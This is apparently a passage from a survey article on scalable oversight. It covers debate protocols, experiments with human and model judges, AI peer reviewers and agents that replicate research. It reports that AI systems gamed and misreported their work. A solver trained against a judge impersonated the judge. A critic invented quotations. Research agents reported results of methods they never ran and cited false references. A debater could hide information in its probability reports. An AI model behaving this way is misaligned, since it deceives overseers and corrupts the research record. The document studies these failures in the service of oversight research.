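The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes, and that the judge never makes a scoring mistake. Bob could pick the right half only because he could count primes himself. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that limit.

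They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit. Their advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole image, not that they were more intelligent. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it didn't.

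### Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but could not solve what they call the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

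Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they found arguments with the same structure for all the physics questions they studied, and those were much harder to tell from honest ones.

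If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a debate that ends at a random step has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because nearly every step anyone checks is correct in both cases. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough for a debater to find any flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

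This can happen even when nobody is dishonest. A research agent may write a long analysis in which one command merges two datasets incorrectly. A critic might be fairly sure that the result is wrong, because it contradicts other work, but not know where the mistake is.

### Rules for debaters with limited computing

One way around the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that under rules like these the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed however long the argument is.

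The drawback is that somebody has to produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. An experiment with complete code and logs comes fairly close to what this protocol needs, but the reasons for choosing that experiment are harder to write out in full.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, can leave most of her argument unwritten. She divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can doubt both claims, and Alice would have to know where the factors are to beat him reliably, so the false argument loses if neither side can find the flaw.

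Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a false argument with effort comparable to the prover's. But an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose a correct argument needs all of its 100 independent steps. Bob, the estimator, can make the conclusion look doubtful by rating each step at 99%, and Alice, the prover, can hardly prove that 99% is too low. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

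The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and repaired the error. Two of them also led work on a simpler protocol, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a social-science paper. Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most correct published papers support it. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers do. If only half or fewer do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her.

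If she claims support from only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules, she loses if Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

The debate can continue inside the paper that Bob picks. If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, a full check three levels down would cover about 970,000 claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of finding the error at each level, one debate exposes a false claim one time in 64, and about 290 debates expose it with 99% probability. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which was not true of prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on the human judge's answers and not on how the judge reaches them.

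These rules suit conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence. The growth claim is more fragile, and its defenders would have to look for a saving that holds under both ways of counting computation.

### What the judge reads and gets wrong

The judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge has to inspect. In their basic method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result Alice gave for that step and the two inputs to it. For *s* steps, this comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. They proved that debate can settle the same broad class of problems when the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits. But they again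 assume all-powerful debaters, and the number of bits is a poor measure of effort if the judge has to learn a field to understand them.

They also assume a judge who gets the last step right. A judge who answers 99% of questions correctly can still be fooled, because the debaters choose the question. If Bob can steer the debate towards the remaining 1%, he can win with a false objection. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on debate, Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make the result worse if the jurors share a bias.

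*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting Bob rewrite a small share of the judge's answers in his own favour, so that Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many mistakes. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is less clear whether it works for limited ones.

A correct verdict may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. She can shade each report up or down to convey information about an unrelated question, and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that did this on purpose would be more like a saboteur than an honest colleague, but a correct verdict can also leave room for error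 in honest research. A debate could correctly conclude that growth saves computing and still leave the judge with a mistaken idea of why.

### Debates before people and models

Early experiments mostly used questions about long passages of text. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer them. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped when the debaters were language models. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried tasks on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

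Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison of human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants, split among five conditions, chose a statement before and after the discussion. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

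People who read a debate on their question went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant. But with around 100 people in each condition, the final 57.6% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so people who read a debate may not have been more accurate than a coin flip.

Combining several people's judgements gave better results. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Further discussion among the people did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Confidence was also informative, since judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though these were only about a quarter of the total.

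Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to language models. Some models answered as themselves, while others were told to hold a general belief about the topic. That belief was true for half of the judgements and false for the rest. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
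| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 52.3% to 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% to 90.4%* | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.8% | 53.8% to 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |

Three small open models all became less accurate when they had no assigned belief, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

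Panels of models didn't solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs voted, their accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. In discussions without that requirement, outnumbered copies that were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those that were wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time.

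Mixed panels were the exception. Seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. Their instructions also gave them different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

These results are weaker evidence against model judges than the paper's title suggests. The models without an assigned belief probably knew most of the facts from training, which left little room to improve. The others were told to argue from a false belief but to revise it if they saw strong reasons, so when they kept the belief, they may sometimes have been following instructions. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

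### A critic the judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it thinks is false. The table shows how much the judge improved over consultancy, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

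| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, the change mostly improved the results of consultancy, and the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. The last two differences in the table could be chance.

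Debate succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and failed in the two pairs where it was not. Judges in the successful pairs also nearly always worked through the critic's objection themselves. By contrast, in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy but only 16% to 31% of the time when there was a critic. The explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

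Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent review did about as well as a full debate on these tasks. In the programming experiments, a second adviser arguing for a solution did not have the same effect, so extra computation alone does not explain the critic's benefit.

### Training against a critic

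Debate can also provide a training signal, which is the main use Irving and colleagues had in mind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't have the right answers. When the model earned a reward simply for convincing the judge, it learned to cheat. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more solutions while the accuracy of those solutions fell.

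In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and each vote against the solver counted for the critic. The judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer. The solver reached 74.7% on new problems, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two scores, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

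The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

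### Why the results differ

A debate can teach a judge facts or help it check reasoning, and the experiments mix the two. Carro and colleagues' human judges knew little about the topics, so they had a lot to learn from two well-informed debaters, while most of the model judges already knew the facts. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem, and the debate gave them a specific objection that they could test. A judge can test a counterexample to a program by working through it, but would have to look up a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s.

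It also matters whether the critic is free to agree, because if it is, its choice to object is itself information for the judge. When the critic must always object, the judge has to rely entirely on the content of the objection. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the solver lost, and late in training it rarely conceded anything.

The studies also use different baselines. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, which makes judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, so some of debate's advantage may come from undoing that effect. Carro and colleagues compare judges' answers with their own earlier ones, which is a harder test for a judge that already does well.

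### When the judge is a peer

Debate theory assumes that the debaters are more capable than the judge, but in a community of limited models, peers fill all three roles. A critic with the same ability, materials and time as the judge has no obvious advantage to pass on, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in the two pairs where the critic lacked an advantage. Carro and colleagues note that accuracy in the 2024 experiments was sometimes lower when the judge was the same model as the debaters. This fits the finding that discussion among equals adds nothing on average.

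There is a little evidence on the other side. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, ran debates about legal contracts in three setups, each with one model in every role. Adding a judge improved accuracy in all three. But the comparison was with the same advocates without a judge, so the improvement doesn't show that a debate beats one model working alone.

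Honest mistakes are a further difficulty. Irving and colleagues rely on lies being harder to defend than to refute, but a debater who believes something false isn't lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured models' opinions on moral and other contentious questions before having them debate, and found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If that is also true of factual questions, a model with a common misconception may defend it as convincingly as another model defends the truth, and a judge who shares it will be easy to persuade.

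Peers can still differ in what they know about a particular piece of work. A critic that has spent a week rerunning an experiment knows more about it than an equally capable judge with ten minutes, just as the debaters in the digit experiment saw an image that the judge could not. Models are also often better at checking an answer than at finding one. The debaters tested by Elasky and colleagues solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but judged 76% to 91% of proposed solutions correctly. A critic can therefore be useful without being a better researcher than the author.

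Debaters who had read all the logs might narrow their dispute over the growth claim to whether a script included the small model's training in the total. A judge of any ability could settle that by running the script. If they narrowed it to whether the total should include that training, the judge would need one of its peers to find a good argument, and enough judgement to recognise it.

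## Whether models can catch errors by reviewing and repeating research

How much an AI reviewer can contribute depends on how closely it examines the work. Researchers have tested reviewers that read only the manuscript, reviewers that inspect the code and logs, and agents that repeat the research.

### Papers that look sound until someone opens the files

Zhang and colleagues built a system called ResearchArena to find out how good agent-written papers are. They gave three off-the-shelf coding agents a subject in computer science, short guidelines and some computing time. Each agent chose its own question, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 subjects, producing 117 papers in total for about $9 apiece.

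The manuscript-only reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI service that scores papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.59 for 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 for 100 that ICLR had rejected. This is weak evidence that Claude Code's papers were as good as the average human submission, because the service scored accepted and rejected papers so similarly. Its averages for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points, while the conference's own reviewers had separated the same papers by 1.52 points.

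Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results, and looked up the references online. Two of the researchers also went through each paper and its files.

| Agent | Manuscript-only score | Artifact-aware score | Papers that contradict their files | Papers with false references | Papers with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
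| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Some of the contradictions were numbers that differed from the logs, and others were methods missing from the code. Kimi Code even reported results for comparison methods it had never run. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference, though they knew agents had written them.

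The drop in scores can't be attributed only to what the files revealed, because the two kinds of review also used different reviewers and instructions. A comparison between subjects is more convincing. When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher in subjects that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than in subjects that run on ordinary processors. When reviewers also saw the files, Codex's advantage disappeared, and Kimi Code scored half a point lower in the graphics-processor subjects than in the others. Harsher reviewing alone would have lowered scores equally in both groups. Experiments on graphics processors fail more often, and reviewers can see those failures in the files.

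Opening the files helps less with weak experiments. Codex's papers mostly matched their logs, but 41% of them relied on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run. More computing power didn't raise Codex's average score, which fell slightly from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated part of the work on eight much faster processors.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, measured how much AI reviewers miss when they rely mainly on the text. They collected 144 papers by AI systems, and a coding agent compared 6,978 of the reported results with the code, running it where necessary. The agent confirmed half of the results and found that 21.2% contradicted the code or its output. For the rest, the code was missing or inconclusive. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its script set the rate at 0.85 and added random noise. In the papers from a 2025 conference for research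 with AI as the main author, AI reviewers missed over 85% of the contradictions, and 16 of the 27 accepted papers contained at least one.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 contradictions that the agent, Claude Code, had flagged in 30 of the papers. The 21.2% is probably too low, because Claude Code apparently missed many contradictions. When Codex checked the same 30 papers, it made more false claims, but the experts confirmed 270 of its findings. However, only 10% of the papers from the newest system in the sample contained any contradiction.

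Human reviewers were also much more critical than an automated one in *MLReplicate* (2026). The automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 agent-written papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the human reviews of those ten papers identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Finding planted errors

Researchers can tell which errors a reviewer misses by planting the errors themselves. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were faulty mathematics, wrong numbers, misrepresented citations and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of errors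 the reviewers found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

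Given the same short request, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini, which is good evidence that a model's ability limits how many errors it finds. But giving Gemini the long instructions instead raised its result by 25 points in one field and 40 in the other.

Claude Code could run programs and download papers under both sets of instructions, but these tools only helped when the instructions got it to use them. In the astrophysics runs with the short request, it read the paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 of them and found 91% of the wrong numbers.

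Even then, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper to check what it said, whereas Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to do so every time. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the literature. Across all types of error, Skepthical found 70.6% in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 alone, with a more concise version of the instructions, found 68.9% and 76.1%. The elaborate system therefore added very little to a strong model except when checking citations in astrophysics, where the model lacked the information it needed.

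The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had rated Claude Code's papers highly in ResearchArena, found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors. It reads only the first 15 pages, so it may have missed a few errors that appeared later.

On unaltered copies of the papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly wrong. Mathematical objections were less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An agent that revises its derivation whenever a reviewer objects would therefore often spoil a correct one, as the worker in CMIP-Forge did with its code. These figures depend heavily on other AI models' judgments of whether a review had found an error, and a person checked those judgments for only one paper.

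In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial service, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, which was more than any one caught alone, but eleven independent reviewers with the same catch rates would almost certainly have caught all 100. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors.

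All seven errors that went undetected were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by comparing it with another number in the paper, but spotting an omission requires knowing what the paper should have included.

Pooling also leaves someone with many comments to sort through. The eleven systems made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many were right. The catch rates depend on the choice of errors, too. The models caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with harder ones.

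The worst results come from an audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026), which planted 145 errors in ICLR submissions and had two open models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model ever detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. The models' average scores were at least 7 even for papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

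Both models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, date from around the start of 2025, so the audit is poor evidence about the best reviewers available now. But it does show that a model can write a fluent, specific-sounding review without looking at what it describes.

### When AI reviews are better than human ones

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reached a far more favourable conclusion. The study used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before their authors submit them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts twice, first with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and then with its own instructions and web search.

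GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews blind, and former journal editors compared a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every measure and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge might prefer AI prose, King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

Other comparisons have been closer. A team at Carnegie Mellon University asked expert scientists to assess each comment in a set of reviews, and found that GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington themselves cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

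Their result is compatible with the planted-error tests because King and Worthington compared reviews with each other, while the tests compared reviews with a list of known errors. A model that finds only 60% of the errors in a paper may well write a better review than a person who finds 30%, roughly the share the *BMJ* reviewers found. Counting incorrect claims doesn't reveal omissions either, because a review can make ten sound points and no incorrect claims but still miss the fatal flaw.

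The reviewers also had different jobs, as those at the Harvard service were supposed to help authors improve a draft, not decide whether its results were good enough to publish. AI reviewers' decisions can be very unstable. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, describes an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim on 200 published papers. Telling four models that a paper had already been revised once raised the share they accepted from 4% to 18%, and from 15.5% to 68.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

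Perhaps the most important difference is who wrote the papers. A reader of a professor's draft can usually assume that the author ran the analysis it describes. The reviewers in ResearchArena couldn't assume that, and they couldn't check it without the files. A community of research agents could reasonably use models like Opus 4.8 to improve its drafts, but approval from a reviewer that saw only the manuscript is weak evidence that the results are real.

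### Rerunning the original analysis

In 2024 Abel Brodeur and his colleagues held a series of contests to see whether AI could help people reproduce published research (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*). They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or the code themselves.

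| Team | Teams that reproduced the results | Major coding errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 |

The 37% figure is out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues describe it as a likely lower bound. The AI-assisted teams' results may be more informative. Those teams reproduced the published results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. Models could therefore get better at reproducing results without getting better at finding errors.

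Agents have become better at reproducing published numbers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. In both this study and Brodeur's, people had confirmed beforehand that the results could be reproduced, so the improvement since 2024 probably isn't due entirely to easier papers.

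Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. When Claude Code had only the research files, it recognised this every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave it the published paper, it recognised this only 63.3% of the time, and otherwise tended to report the number printed in the paper. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents such copying by giving agents the original data and a description of the methods, but never the original code, the results or the paper.

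A matching number can also be misleading because of how the model got it. *ReproBridge* (November 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 805 of 1,029 published machine-learning results using the researchers' released code. AI auditors then inspected its methods. One rejected 63 of the matches and a second rejected 41, which lowered the success rate to 72.1% and 74.2% respectively. Agents that have to write the code themselves may count a figure copied from the paper, or the result of a substitute method, as a successful replication, according to *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026). That paper's system runs checks outside the agent before a claim can be marked as done.

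Salunkhe and colleagues set a harder test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, some of which lacked code or the trained model. The best of four agents reproduced the main result of 41% of the papers that had code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% when agents had to train the model themselves and 15% when they had to write the code. None of the agents ran on the strongest models of the time. They also stopped early, and their failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing budget. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A better protocol could probably prevent some of these failures.

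Nobody had confirmed that all 100 results were reproducible, so some failures may have been due to flaws in the papers. This makes a failed attempt hard to interpret. Suppose that 80% of published results are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the others. A failure then raises the chance that a result is unsound from 20% to only 30%. If the agent could reproduce 93% of sound results, a failure would raise that chance to 78%. A community of weak replicators would therefore cast doubt on many sound results.

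In 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers accepted by ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, during a 19-day event. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants examined 2,226 papers, fully reproduced 266, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong. Hugging Face, which ran the event, asked participants to record their work claim by claim where possible, so others can at least see where two teams disagreed.

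The event also exposed real errors, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose stated method differed from its code. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes similar corrections after other audits, and warns that an auditor's own mistakes can make a paper's valid results look wrong.

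### Redoing the calculation from scratch

An agent that doesn't use the authors' code can't inherit their coding mistakes. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recomputed results from 111 computational physics papers that had used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent read each paper, decided which calculations would fit into two to four hours, and ran them. Its answers were within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims.

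Huang hadn't asked for criticism, but the agent raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers. It raised 85 of its 88 concerns only after running a calculation. One paper reported a gap of 571 millielectronvolts between two energy levels in tungsten disulfide. The agent calculated 429, much closer to the laboratory measurements of 400 to 410. For a similar material, its result was within 2% of the paper's, which suggested that its method was sound.

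Huang estimates that reading alone would have caught problems in only 2 of the 111 papers, and concludes that criticism comes from doing the work, not from reading. That conclusion is too strong, because the agent was instructed to reproduce each paper, not to review it. When Zubeldia and colleagues told models to look for errors, the models found many just by reading. Huang's result is stronger evidence that calculation exposes problems a reader has missed than of how much a careful reader could find.

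### Errors that survive repetition

One of Huang's papers shows how researchers can repeat a study accurately any number of times and still reach a false conclusion. In 2016 Giovanni Pizzi and colleagues calculated that tiny transistors made from atom-thin arsenic or antimony would meet the industry's performance targets. They assumed no electrical resistance where the metal contacts touch the material. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same assumption will get the same answer.

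Huang gave a fresh agent a working version of the whole calculation and told it to list its doubts about the physics before using any tools. It listed 14, including the missing contact resistance. In an earlier version that started with the tools, an agent had listed only five, mostly ones the tools could easily test. Further calculations suggested that the smallest transistor, with a gate 5 nanometres long, would meet the targets only if the contact resistance were about a quarter of the lowest ever measured. The 21 concerns in the published peer reviews don't include this problem. The agent found it by looking for what the paper had left out, which an instruction to repeat the work would not have required.

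Separate attempts can also share an error because they use the same standard method. The usual approximation in this field underestimates a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to start conducting, by 30% to 50%. A hundred agents using it would agree closely on a gap that is much too small. In the transistor case, a more accurate method raised the gap by 69%, but changed the current by only about 4%.

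Repeating a study also doesn't fix a bad measure. Participants in the ICML event found an evaluation that was distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long for a model. In ResearchArena, many of Codex's papers accurately reported what their logs contained, but the experiments were too small to answer the papers' questions, and a perfect reproduction would not answer them either.

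Repeating a study more times helps very little when most of the remaining errors are ones that a rerun cannot expose. Suppose 30% of a community's results are wrong, and a rerun exposes half of these errors nine times out of ten but never exposes the other half. If every sound result passes, 19% of the results that survive one rerun are still wrong. After a second rerun the figure is about 17.8%, and further reruns cannot bring it below 17.6%. Lowering it further requires someone to suspect that the method or the measure needs changing, and to change it.

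## What communities of AI research agents have produced

Researchers have mostly tested review, replication and debate one at a time, but in a working community each affects the others. An early result can draw in labs that would otherwise have tried something else, and agents may change what they write to suit a journal's referees. Since 2025 several groups have run whole institutions for research agents, including a funding system, journals and a conference.

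### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

The best-documented trial ran for twelve weeks in 2026, and its organisers published the results in November. According to Maier, it began in one human laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People chose the topics, set the budgets and provided the hardware, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created.

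In most of the experiments, agents trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check a result by running code. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, or about 2,000 per study, to the files they came from. The organisers released the papers, code, data, reviews and chat logs, so outsiders can check the work too.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours of announcing a result. Nobody knows how many errors went uncorrected, so it is hard to judge whether 32 is a lot. Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that those numbers were genuine, but it doesn't show whether the experiments were sound.

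Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports in psychology that Scheel and her colleagues examined. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. The agents therefore seem to have had little of the publication bias that distorts human science, although some negative results may have come from poor hypotheses or experiments that were too small.

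### A journal run by agents

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editor and referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text. They objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to broken ones because they could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

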